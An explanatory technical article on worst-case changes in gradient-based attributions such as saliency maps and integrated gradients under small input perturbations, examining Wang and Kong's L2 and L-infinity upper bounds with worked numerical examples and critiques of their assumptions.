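# Upper bounds on how far gradient-based attributions can move under small input perturbations

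## Gradient-based attributions and the problem of their worst-case change

A gradient-based attribution is a set of scores, computed from a neural network's derivatives, that indicate how strongly each feature of an input affects a chosen output. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the image to show which regions the classification rests on. Wang and Kong (2023) point out in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* that practitioners rely on such maps in medical imaging, drug discovery and risk management. However, two images that look identical, and that the network labels identically, can have very different maps. An upper bound on the worst-case change is a number that the difference between the two maps cannot exceed if the second image is within a stated distance of the first.

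### Three attribution methods

A classifier with k labels computes k numbers, the logits, and predicts the label whose logit is largest. For a fixed label, f(x) is its logit at the input x, a vector of d features. The attribution g(x) is a vector of d scores.

The simplest choice is the saliency map, which is the gradient itself:

g(x) = ∇f(x)

Its i-th score is the rate at which f changes when feature i alone changes. Input times gradient multiplies each of these rates by the value of the feature:

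g(x) = x ⊙ ∇f(x)

where ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Both methods look at the network only at x, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature receives no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 is what raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input a to x:

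g(x) = (x − a) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(a + t(x − a)) dt

In the flat example, IG gives the feature a score of 1, the full change in output. IG scores always sum to f(x) − f(a), a property called completeness. The baseline a stands for the absence of information, and for images it is commonly all black. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other baselines in use, including the average of the data and a blurred copy of the input.

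Wang and Kong use the black image a as the baseline and set f(a) = 0 "without loss of generality". This is harmless for a single label, since subtracting a constant from f does not change its gradients. It needs more care when labels are compared, because the logits generally take different values at the black image, and subtracting a separate constant from each may change which is largest.

A small example shows how the methods differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂, with input (2, 2) and baseline (0, 0), so that the output rises from 0 to 10. The gradient is (2x₁, 3), so the saliency map is (4, 3), and multiplying by the input gives (8, 6). For IG, the gradient at a fraction t of the way along the line is (4t, 3). Its average is (2, 3), and multiplying by the input gives (4, 6). The IG scores sum to 10, as completeness requires, but the input times gradient scores sum to 14. The saliency map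 ranks the first feature higher, while IG ranks the second higher. Both rankings are valid, because the output near (2, 2) responds more to x₁, but x₂ contributed 6 of the 10 units of increase from the baseline.

### Measuring perturbations and changes in attribution

A perturbation δ is a vector added to the input x, either deliberately or by noise. Its L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among its entries. The perturbed input x + δ stays within a ball around x if the L2 norm is at most ε, and within a box if the L-infinity norm is.

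In high dimensions the two limits allow very different perturbations. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every feature move by up to eight steps. If all of them move by eight steps, the L2 length of the perturbation is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, moves each feature by only about 0.0018, less than half a step.

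The change in the attribution needs its own measure. Euclidean distance is the length of g(x + δ) − g(x). Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, ignoring their lengths. The vectors (4, 3) and (8, 6) are a Euclidean distance of 5 apart, but their cosine distance is zero because they point the same way. A heat map scaled to its own maximum would look the same for both. Between (4, 3) and (4, 6), the Euclidean distance is only 3, but the angle is about 19 degrees and the cosine distance is about 0.06.

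### Jacobians, Hessians and singular values

How quickly an attribution changes near x depends on its derivatives. The attribution Jacobian A(x) is the d-by-d matrix with entries A_ij = ∂g_i/∂x_j, the rate at which score i changes as feature j changes. The saliency map consists of first derivatives of f, so its attribution Jacobian is the matrix of second derivatives of f, called the input Hessian H(x). The network Jacobian, by contrast, is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs, or of one of its layers, with respect to the input.

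A matrix turns a ball of vectors into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the ball along the ellipsoid's axes. The largest singular value, or spectral norm, is the most the matrix can multiply a vector's length by. For a symmetric matrix such as the Hessian, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. In the small example, no term of f mixes the two features, so all three attribution Jacobians are diagonal and their singular values are the diagonal entries.

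| Method | Scores at (2, 2) | Sum of scores | Diagonal of A(x) | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | (4, 3) | 7 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | (8, 6) | 14 | 8, 3 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | (4, 6) | 10 | 4, 3 | 4 |

Many networks are not smooth enough for this calculation. The ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, makes each logit piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each piece, so the Hessian is zero there, but the gradient jumps at the border between two pieces. A bound on the saliency map based on the Hessian at x would therefore be zero, even where a tiny step across a border changes the map abruptly.

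Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, avoided the vanishing derivatives by substituting the softplus function,

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

which approaches ReLU as the parameter β grows. The gap between the two functions is widest at z = 0, where it equals (log 2)/β, while the second derivative of softplus peaks at β/4. A closer imitation of ReLU thus has sharper curvature: at β = 10 the gap is about 0.07 and the peak 2.5, and at β = 100 they are 0.007 and 25. Wang and Kong make the same substitution, so their bounds describe the smoothed network.

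The choice of which output to differentiate also matters. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) differentiates the logit of the predicted class, as is common. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) instead differentiates the logarithm of the predicted probability. This function is curved even where the logits are linear, so its second derivatives can be nonzero in a ReLU network, though its gradient still jumps at the borders between linear regions.

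### Attributions that change while the prediction does not

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) drew attention to the fragility of attributions in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, where they looked for small perturbations that change the attribution but not the predicted label. They tested three methods on 512 correctly classified photographs from the ImageNet collection: the saliency map, IG, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network. When they randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 8 intensity levels, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top thousand. This figure overstates the effect of the noise, since the overall shape of the maps did not change much. Deliberately chosen perturbations of the same size did change the shape, and in one case moved the emphasis from a truck to a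 cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three to disturb.

Part of their explanation is that the input has many dimensions. Suppose the score is q(w·x), where q is a smooth curve and w is a fixed vector of weights. To first order, a perturbation δ changes every entry of the gradient by the same relative amount, (w·δ) q″/q′. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the largest possible w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and equal entries, that sum is √d, or about 55 for an image of 3,072 features, so many small changes add up to a large one. In this simple model, the direction that most changes the attribution also most changes the prediction. In deeper networks the two directions can differ and even be orthogonal, so the attribution map can change while the predicted label stays the same.

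Dombrowski and colleagues went further by steering the attribution towards a picture they chose. They perturbed a photograph of a dog so that its heat map resembled that of a cat, and another image so that its map displayed a message that the explanation had been manipulated. They ran the procedure on 100 images for each of six attribution methods on one network, and got similar results on three other architectures and a second dataset. Every image in the main experiment kept its classification, and the median change in the network's output vector was on the order of 0.001. They attribute the effect to the curvature of the surfaces on which the output is constant.

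Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the saliency map correctly reports the network's local sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed input, and that the map changes because this sensitivity differs so much between the two. The problem persists in newer models. Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for the perturbation that most rotates the attribution, with a penalty on changes to the output. They then scaled both attributions to length 1 and measured the distance between them, which can be at most 2. With nothing done to improve robustness, they found an average distance of 0.61 for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 0.11 for the transformer ViT-B/16. A distance of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of roughly 35 degrees, but the distance for ResNet50 varies greatly from image to image, with a spread of 0.5.

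### The maximisation problem

Results of this kind say how far somebody managed to move an attribution. Wang and Kong ask how far anybody could. For a trained network and a given input x, they pose the problem

maximise D(g(x), g(x + δ)) over all δ
subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and to x and x + δ receiving the same predicted label

where D is the Euclidean or the cosine distance, the norm is L2 or L-infinity, and both attributions refer to the same output. Ghorbani and colleagues had already written down a problem of nearly the same form, but as a target for attacks. Dropping the condition on the label only enlarges the set of permitted perturbations, so a bound for the problem without it remains valid, if perhaps loose, for the problem with it.

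Dombrowski and colleagues bounded the change of the normalised gradient in terms of curvature four years before Wang and Kong, who somewhat generously describe their own work as the first attempt at an upper bound on attribution differences. However, the earlier inequality contains a constant that depends on the network's weights, and Dombrowski and colleagues did not use it to calculate a numerical bound for individual images, as Wang and Kong set out to do.

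We can solve the problem by hand for the small function above. The function has a single output, so there is no label to preserve. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the IG scores by (4δ₁ + δ₁², 3δ₂). With an L2 limit of 0.1, the Euclidean change is largest when δ₁ = 0.1 and δ₂ = 0, where it equals 0.41. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, both features can move by 0.1, and the maximum rises to about 0.51.

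Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the maximum change tries the perturbation (0.06, 0.08), which has L2 length 0.1. The attribution changes by 0.34. An attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so failing to find a larger change does not show that none exists. An upper bound requires an inequality that covers all permitted perturbations. In the example, the first IG score changes at a rate of 2x₁, which is at most 4.2 because x₁ cannot exceed 2.1, and the second changes at a rate of 3. No perturbation within the L2 limit can therefore move the attribution by more than 4.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The true maximum is 0.41. The first-order estimate, which uses only the singular value at x, is 4 × 0.1 = 0.40, slightly below the true maximum.

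In a real network, such arithmetic cannot find the maximum. The distance is a function of thousands of variables with many local maxima, and reaching one of them in a search does not rule out a higher one elsewhere.

### Estimates from sampling and search

Two earlier measures of attribution stability have this limitation. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed a local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest ratio, over nearby inputs, of the distance between attributions to the distance between the inputs. They searched for it with a derivative-free optimiser, allowing 200 evaluations for most methods. For one photograph of a dog, they found a nearly indistinguishable copy that the classifier gave the same label, with probability 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but whose saliency map was remarkably different. For inputs without a natural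 notion of a small shift, such as categorical data, they also defined a version that compares only examples in the test set.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest distance between attributions within radius r, without dividing by the distance between inputs. With Euclidean distance and an L2 radius, this is Wang and Kong's problem without the label condition. Yeh and colleagues prefer it partly because the ratio may have no finite maximum for the gradient of a ReLU network, which can jump by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short step. The distance stays finite as long as the attribution scores do. The true local Lipschitz constant times r is an upper bound on max-sensitivity, but an estimate of that constant found by search may be too low to give one.

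Max-sensitivity is estimated by random sampling, which takes little compute but can badly underestimate the worst case in high dimensions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, with any fixed direction. If an attribution is sensitive mainly along one direction, a typical random perturbation changes it only about 2 per cent as much as a perturbation of the same size along that direction.

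A small worst-case change does not prove that an attribution is good. Yeh and colleagues observe that a method that returns the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero but explains nothing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. An engineer debugging an unstable network may want the attribution to reflect its instabilities, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon may want an attribution that is more stable than the network.

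## The first-order bound for L2 perturbations

In their Theorem 1, Wang and Kong bound the Euclidean change in an attribution by ε times the largest singular value of the attribution Jacobian. They assume that the attribution g is linear within the ball of radius ε around x. A perturbation δ then changes the attribution by Aδ, where A is the Jacobian at x, so the largest possible change is the most that A can stretch a vector of length ε.

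### Deriving the bound

For any perturbation δ, the change in the attribution is

g(x + δ) − g(x) = Aδ + R(δ)

where Aδ is the linear part and R(δ) is the remainder. With A_ij = ∂g_i/∂x_j, the i-th entry of Aδ adds up A_ij δ_j over all features j. If g is linear on the ball, the remainder is zero and the squared length of the change is

‖Aδ‖₂² = (Aδ)ᵀ(Aδ) = δᵀAᵀAδ = δᵀPδ

with P = AᵀA. This matrix is symmetric, and δᵀPδ is never negative because it is a squared length. P therefore has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d ≥ 0. Any perturbation is a combination s₁v₁ + … + s_dv_d of them, so

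δᵀPδ = λ₁s₁² + … + λ_ds_d² ≤ λ₁(s₁² + … + s_d²) = λ₁‖δ‖₂² ≤ λ₁ε²

The square root of λ₁ is the largest singular value of A, written σ₁. Taking square roots on both sides gives the theorem:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ σ₁ε

Both inequalities become equalities when δ = ±εv₁, where v₁ is the top right singular vector of A, the direction in input space that A stretches most. These two perturbations therefore attain the bound.

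To keep the attribution from changing by more than ω, one can solve the same inequality for the perturbation size, which gives ω/σ₁.

Wang and Kong begin their proof by stating that the squared change is at most ‖Aδ‖₂². Under the linearity assumption, the two are equal. Without it, the remainder can make the change larger than ‖Aδ‖₂, so the inequality does not extend the theorem to attributions that are only approximately linear.

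To support the assumption, they measured the remainder for IG on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs. Its length was between 0.07 and 0.09 for a range of L-infinity perturbation sizes, which they call negligible next to the average attribution length of 3.47. Comparing the remainder with the change they want to bound is more informative. Their first-order L-infinity bounds for IG on CIFAR-10 lie between 0.48 and 0.76 at ε = 0.1, so the remainder is roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the bound.

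### The order of the indices

Wang and Kong write H for the derivative of the attribution and define P as HHᵀ. In the main text they write the product with the perturbation as δᵀH, so H must be the transpose of A, and HHᵀ is AᵀA. In the supplement they define the entries of H for IG as ∂g_i/∂x_j, which makes H equal to A and HHᵀ equal to AAᵀ.

AᵀA and AAᵀ have the same eigenvalues, so both give the same L2 bound. For the saliency map, the two matrices are identical because the Hessian is symmetric. For IG and input times gradient, they generally have different eigenvectors, and only those of AᵀA are input perturbation directions.

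For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, both IG scores are x₁x₂/2. At the input (6, 2), the scores are (6, 6) and both rows of A are (1, 3). The largest singular value of A is √20, about 4.47. A perturbation along the top eigenvector of AᵀA, (0.32, 0.95), changes the attribution by 4.47 times the perturbation's length, while one along the top eigenvector of AAᵀ, (0.71, 0.71), changes it by only 4 times its length. A program that mixes up the two matrices therefore computes the right L2 bound but the wrong worst-case perturbation. Under an L-infinity limit, the bound can also be wrong, because it depends on the individual entries of P.

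### An example with three features

Consider the function

f(x) = ½[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²]

where the features could be the brightnesses of three pixels. The output is zero when all three are equal and grows with the contrast between them. The first score of the saliency map is 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃, and the other two follow the same pattern. The Hessian therefore has 2 in each diagonal position and −1 everywhere else.

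Multiplying a perturbation δ by this matrix gives a vector whose i-th entry is 3δ_i − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃). The result is 3δ when the entries of δ sum to zero, and zero when all three entries are equal. The eigenvalues are therefore 3, 3 and 0, and for ε = 0.1 the bound is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

| Perturbation of length 0.1 | Change in the saliency map | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.071, −0.071, 0) | (0.212, −0.212, 0) | 0.30 |
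| (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.24 |
| (0.058, 0.058, 0.058) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The bound is exact here because the saliency map of a quadratic function is linear, so the remainder is zero for perturbations of any size. The largest eigenvalue occurs twice, so the worst-case perturbations form a circle made up of every vector of length 0.1 whose entries sum to zero.

### Computing the largest singular value

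For an image of 3,072 features, A has about 9.4 million entries. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has nearly 23 billion, or about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Finding the largest singular value requires only products of A and Aᵀ with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming A. The Jacobian-vector product Av is the derivative of g(x + sv) with respect to s at s = 0. The vector-Jacobian product Aᵀu is the gradient of the scalar uᵀg(x).

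Power iteration starts from a random vector v of length 1, computes u = Av, then computes Aᵀu and rescales the result to length 1 to obtain the next v. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component of v along the i-th right singular vector v_i by σ_i². The component along v₁ grows fastest, so v turns towards v₁ and the length of Av approaches σ₁.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) describes this alternation for the Jacobian of a whole network. It also explains how to compute Av with software that offers only vector-Jacobian products. The product Aᵀu is linear in u, so differentiating again, this time with respect to u, gives Av. For saliency maps, both steps are products with the Hessian. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, computed such products for a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, while training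 it on CIFAR-10 to have small input Hessians. On one A100 GPU, each iteration added 14.4 seconds to a pass through the 50,000 training images, or about 0.3 milliseconds per image. IG takes more computation because each product needs a Hessian-vector product at every point used to approximate the integral.

Power iteration never overestimates σ₁. For a unit vector v, the length of Av is at most σ₁, and it equals σ₁ only if v is a top singular vector. If the iteration stops early, the estimate is too low to be an upper bound.

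In high dimensions the error can be large. Suppose one singular value is 3 and the other 3,071 are 1.5. A typical random starting vector has only 1/3,072 of its squared length along v₁, so the first estimate is about 1.50. The estimate is 1.51 after one round, 1.66 after two, and 2.95 after four. A rule that stops when the estimate changes by less than 1 per cent would stop after the first round, at about half the correct value.

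Cui and colleagues recommend the Lanczos algorithm, which combines the vectors from all previous steps and usually converges faster than power iteration. In their timings, both methods took about 291 seconds per pass with 16 iterations. The networks they trained with Lanczos classified 38.5 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 34.8 per cent with power iteration. They attribute the gap to power iteration converging more slowly on matrices of this size, though accuracy under attack is only indirect evidence of that. The Lanczos estimate also approaches σ₁ from below.

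*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that bounds σ₁ from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is at least σ₁. The method then replaces the matrix G by GᵀG, which squares every singular value, and repeats. After t squarings, the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm is still an upper bound on σ₁, and it tightens with each step because the largest singular value makes up more of the sum. For the three-feature example, the successive bounds are 4.24, 3.57, 3.27 and 3.13. In the paper's comparison, Gram iteration reached the exact value to numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, Gram iteration needs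 the full matrix A. Building it for 3,072 features takes thousands of products per image, which is feasible, but doing so for 150,000 features is hardly feasible.

The difference matters most when other people rely on the result as a guarantee. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a program that uses such norms to certify that no small perturbation can change a classification. They rescaled the weights of a handwritten-digit network so that its true sensitivity stayed essentially the same but the program computed norms that were far too small. The program then certified 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust, and they found perturbations that defeated the certificate for 8,682 of them. A programming error caused this failure, but Tobler and colleagues also rejected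 power iteration for their own certifier because it does not guarantee an upper bound.

Rounding errors can push a computed value below σ₁ even when the method approaches σ₁ from above. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that avoiding these errors with exact rational arithmetic takes tens of hours for the 3,072-input first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. A certifier does this computation once per network, but an attribution bound needs a new matrix for every image. The paper's method instead uses floating-point arithmetic and adds an allowance for the accumulated error to the bound.

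### The correction factor

Wang and Kong recognise that the attribution may not be linear, and their Theorem 3 multiplies the bound by a factor c ≥ 1 to allow for the remainder R(δ). They require each entry of R(δ) to lie between −(c − 1) and (c − 1) times the corresponding entry of Aδ. Read literally, this is impossible for c > 1 wherever an entry of Aδ is negative, because the lower limit would exceed the upper one. The argument works if the condition uses absolute values, so that |R(δ)ᵢ| ≤ (c − 1)|(Aδ)ᵢ| for every i. The total change is then at most c‖Aδ‖₂, and hence at most cσ₁ε. It would also be enough for ‖R(δ)‖₂ to be at most (c − 1)σ₁ε. Either condition must hold for every δ in the ball.

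A proof of this kind needs an upper limit on the remainder. In practice, Wang and Kong compute c from a single perturbation:

c = max{1, ‖g(x + εv₁) − g(x)‖₂ / (σ₁ε)}

This formula comes from estimating the length of the remainder at εv₁ as the length of the actual change minus the length of the linear part. By the triangle inequality, the true remainder is at least that long, so the estimate is a lower bound, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound.

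Multiplying the formula by σ₁ε gives the corrected bound as the larger of σ₁ε and the change that the perturbation εv₁ produces. When c is greater than 1, the corrected bound equals the change from that one perturbation, so the true maximum is at least as large. The corrected bound is then an upper bound only if no other perturbation produces a larger change.

The correction can work or fail depending on the sign of v₁. In the earlier IG example, x₁² + 3x₂ at (2, 2), the first-order bound of 0.40 fell short of the true maximum. If the program returns v₁ = (1, 0), the measured change is 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41, and the factor of 1.025 corrects the bound. If it returns (−1, 0), an equally valid singular vector, the measured change is 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39, so the factor stays at 1 and the bound remains too low.

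The error is larger when the curvature lies in another direction. The function 1.5x₁² + (50/3)x₂³ has the saliency map (3x₁, 50x₂²). At the origin, the map's Jacobian has singular values 3 and 0, so the first-order bound for ε = 0.1 is 0.3. The map is linear along the first feature, and c is 1. Yet moving the second feature by 0.1 changes the map by 0.5. A network can behave similarly when a perturbation crosses a smoothed ReLU kink that does not lie along v₁.

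Wang and Kong report that some attacks exceeded the first-order bound but none exceeded the corrected one. The correction factor was therefore enough for the attacks they observed, but it does not guarantee that the bound holds in general.

### Keeping the predicted label

The maximisation problem also requires x and x + δ to receive the same label. Wang and Kong handle this condition in Proposition 1, for attribution methods that satisfy completeness. Let y be the predicted label, y′ a rival, and A_y and A_y′ the attribution Jacobians for their logits. If the attributions are linear, the label does not change from y to y′ as long as

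[(A_y′ − A_y)ᵀ1] · δ < f_y(x) − f_y′(x)

where 1 is the vector of all ones. This looks like a condition on attributions, but the attributions cancel out. By completeness, the scores sum to f(x) − f(a). Differentiating that sum with respect to x_j adds up column j of A on one side and leaves ∂f/∂x_j on the other, so

Aᵀ1 = ∇f(x)

In the example with f = x₁x₂, the columns of A sum to 2 and 6, and the gradient at (6, 2) is indeed (2, 6). Proposition 1 therefore becomes

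(∇f_y′(x) − ∇f_y(x)) · δ < f_y(x) − f_y′(x)

This is the ordinary linearised margin condition. The right-hand side is the margin of the predicted label over its rival, and the left-hand side estimates, to first order, how much the perturbation reduces that margin. The baseline logits do not appear in the condition, so it does not require setting them to zero. Attributions no longer appear in it either, so it applies equally to the saliency map and to input times gradient.

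The linearity assumption is also strong for IG. If A is constant throughout the ball, then by the same identity the gradient of the logit, Aᵀ1, is constant too. An IG attribution can therefore be exactly linear throughout the ball only if the logit is linear there, which makes the saliency map constant.

If M is the difference of the two gradients and b > 0 is the lead, the condition is M·δ < b. The values M·(εv₁) and M·(−εv₁) are negatives of each other, so at least one is no greater than zero and the corresponding worst-case perturbation satisfies the condition. Requiring the label to beat one rival therefore leaves the first-order bound at σ₁ε. The same argument works under an L-infinity limit, because δ and −δ are both in the box and give the same value of δᵀPδ.

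Wang and Kong apply the argument only to the label with the second-highest logit. With several rival labels, one condition can exclude εv₁ and another can exclude −εv₁. In the earlier example of the IG scores of x₁² + 3x₂ at (2, 2), A is diagonal with entries 4 and 3. Suppose two rivals trail the predicted label by 0.6. The first gains 10 units on it for each unit that x₁ rises, and the second gains 10 for each unit that x₁ falls. The predicted label then stays the same only if x₁ moves by less than 0.06. To first order, the worst permitted perturbation is close to (0.06, 0.08), which changes the attribution by 0.34. The bound of 0.40 remains valid for the linearised problem but is no longer tight.

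Wang and Kong argue that, with several rivals under an L-infinity limit, the maximum is still attainable if at least one corner of the box satisfies all the conditions. This would follow if every corner produced the maximum change, but that is not generally true. In the three-feature example, raising every feature by ε reaches a corner but leaves the saliency map unchanged.

The product M·δ is at most ε‖M‖₂. If ε‖M‖₂ is below b for every rival, no permitted perturbation can change the label to first order, so the label condition has no effect. Tobler and colleagues use a version of this test that does not rely on linearity, replacing ‖M‖₂ with an upper bound on how fast the lead can shrink anywhere in input space.

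### Changes in the output

A perturbation can change a model's output considerably without changing the label. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual notion of attributional robustness "largely ignores the difference in the model's outputs". If a network responds very differently to two images that look alike, a faithful attribution should perhaps differ too, and it would be a mistake to blame the attribution method for the change. In one of their tests, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies of an image with uniform noise of up to 0.05, and 85 per cent with noise of up to 0.06.

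They therefore count two inputs as similar only if both the inputs and their logits for the predicted class are close. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average Euclidean distance between an input's attribution and those of similar inputs. To produce the similar inputs, they train a separate generative network for each image, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

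They compared attribution methods on well-trained and badly trained networks for three datasets. On CIFAR-10, an existing sensitivity measure ranked IG last on the well-trained network (83.9 per cent accuracy) but fourth on the badly trained one (56.9 per cent). Their own measure gave the same ranking on both. This stability suits their aim of judging attribution methods separately from networks, but does not by itself show that the ranking is right. They allowed the logit to differ by as much as 5, a deliberately high limit meant to cover most inputs that keep the label, so the experiments restricted the output less strictly than the definition suggests. Because the measure is an average, it gives little information about the worst case.

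The label constraint addresses part of the objection because it rules out the misclassified copies, but it still allows a perturbation that removes nearly all of the predicted label's lead. If the lead is 5, the label's logit can fall by almost 5. Wang and Kong's bound also can't separate the method's effect from the network's, since σ₁ depends on both.

A direct limit on the change in the logit, by contrast, can lower the bound. To first order, it requires |∇f·δ| ≤ τ for some tolerance τ. This condition treats δ and −δ alike, so it can exclude both worst-case perturbations at once. However, the first-order maximum cannot fall below σ₂ε. Even at τ = 0, where δ must be perpendicular to the gradient, some combination of v₁ and the second singular vector v₂ still satisfies the condition, and A stretches every such combination by at least σ₂.

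In the three-feature example, σ₂ equals σ₁, so the limit does not reduce the bound. At x = (1, 0, 0), the output is 1 and the saliency map is (2, −1, −1). The perturbation (0, 0.071, −0.071) is perpendicular to the gradient and raises the output only to 1.015, but it changes the saliency map by the full 0.3 and rotates it by about 7 degrees. The manipulated heat maps of Dombrowski and colleagues show that attributions in real networks can also change greatly while the outputs stay nearly constant. The output penalty that Mehrpanah and colleagues use in their attacks discourages changes in the output without forbidding them.

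## The first-order bound for L-infinity perturbations

An L-infinity limit lets every feature change by up to ε at the same time, so the permitted perturbations fill a box instead of a ball. If the attribution is linear on the box, the largest change is ε times

‖A‖∞→2 = max ‖As‖₂ over all vectors s with entries between −1 and 1

This number is the infinity-to-2 norm of the attribution Jacobian A. No efficient method computes it for every matrix, so Wang and Kong derive two upper bounds on it (Corollary 1 and Theorem 2).

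The linearity assumption must hold farther from x here than it did for the L2 ball. With 3,072 features and ε = 0.1, a corner of the box is a Euclidean distance of √3072 × 0.1, or about 5.5, from x, while the L2 ball with the same ε reaches only 0.1. Some corners also have pixel values outside the valid range, but including them can only raise the maximum, so an upper bound still holds.

### Why the box is harder than the ball

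Rotating the coordinate axes to line up with the eigenvectors of P = AᵀA leaves the ball unchanged and splits δᵀPδ into one term per eigenvector. The same rotation tilts a box, so the limits on the individual features do not line up with the eigenvectors.

The maximum still lies at a corner. If every entry of δ except δ_i is fixed, δᵀPδ is a parabola in δ_i with leading coefficient P_ii. This coefficient is never negative, so the parabola is highest at one end of the interval from −ε to ε. Moving each entry in turn to its better end leads to a corner without lowering the value. However, a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, a number with 925 digits for 3,072 features.

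In the three-feature example, the set of allowed perturbations has only eight corners. Squaring the Hessian gives a matrix P with 6 on the diagonal and −3 elsewhere. The two corners where all features move the same way leave the saliency map unchanged. At the other six, one feature moves in the opposite direction from the other two. For ε = 0.1, the perturbation (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) changes the map by (0.2, 0.2, −0.4). The length of this change, 0.490, is the true maximum.

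Larger problems offer no general shortcut. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, prove that computing the infinity-to-2 norm is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it for every matrix in polynomial time unless P = NP (here P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time). They start from the maximum-cut problem: divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Let M be a matrix with one row per edge, containing 1 at one end of the edge, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere. A vector s of signs assigns each vertex to a group. The entry of Ms for an edge is ±2 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so

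‖Ms‖₂² = 4 × (number of edges cut)

An algorithm that computes the norm would therefore solve the maximum-cut problem. A saliency map's Jacobian is always symmetric, but symmetry does not make the problem easier, since MᵀM is also the square of a symmetric matrix.

The three-feature example is a maximum-cut problem on a triangle. The function f is half the squared length of Mx, so its Hessian is MᵀM, and P is three times that Hessian. Any division of a triangle's vertices cuts at most two of the three edges, so the maximum is 3 × 4 × 2 × ε² = 24ε², or 0.490² for ε = 0.1.

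Computing a very accurate approximation is also hard. Hendrickx and Olshevsky's theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm with a guaranteed relative error of about 0.75 per cent. These results concern the hardest matrices, and the Jacobian of a particular image may be much easier. For instance, if P is diagonal, every corner gives the same value.

### Two relaxations

Corollary 1 encloses the box in a ball that touches its corners. Each squared entry of δ is at most ε², so ‖δ‖₂ is at most √d ε, and the L2 bound for a ball of that radius gives

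‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ √d σ₁ε

Wang and Kong prove a more general version for any p-norm with p > 2, in which the factor is d^(1/2 − 1/p). The bound is exact if some corner direction is a top right singular vector of A. In the three-feature example, the entries of those vectors sum to zero, which three entries of equal size cannot do, so the bound of √3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.520 is larger than the true maximum of 0.490.

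Theorem 2 keeps the box and drops the signs. Since each product δ_iδ_j lies between −ε² and ε²,

δᵀPδ = Σ P_ij δ_i δ_j ≤ ε² Σ |P_ij|

where both sums run over all pairs of features. Taking the square root gives ε√(Σ|P_ij|). In the example, the diagonal entries contribute 18 to the sum and the six others another 18, so the bound is √36 × 0.1 = 0.600.

Unlike the L2 bound, Theorem 2 depends on the order of the factors in P. For input times gradient on the function ½(x₁ + x₂ − 4)² at (1, 3), the rows of A are (1, 1) and (3, 3). Raising both features by ε changes the scores by (2ε, 6ε), a vector of length 6.32ε. All entries of AᵀA are 10, which gives exactly this value. The entries of AAᵀ are 2, 6, 6 and 18, which would give 5.66ε. A program that uses AAᵀ can therefore report an invalid bound that is below the first-order maximum.

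### Is Theorem 2 exact, and is it tighter?

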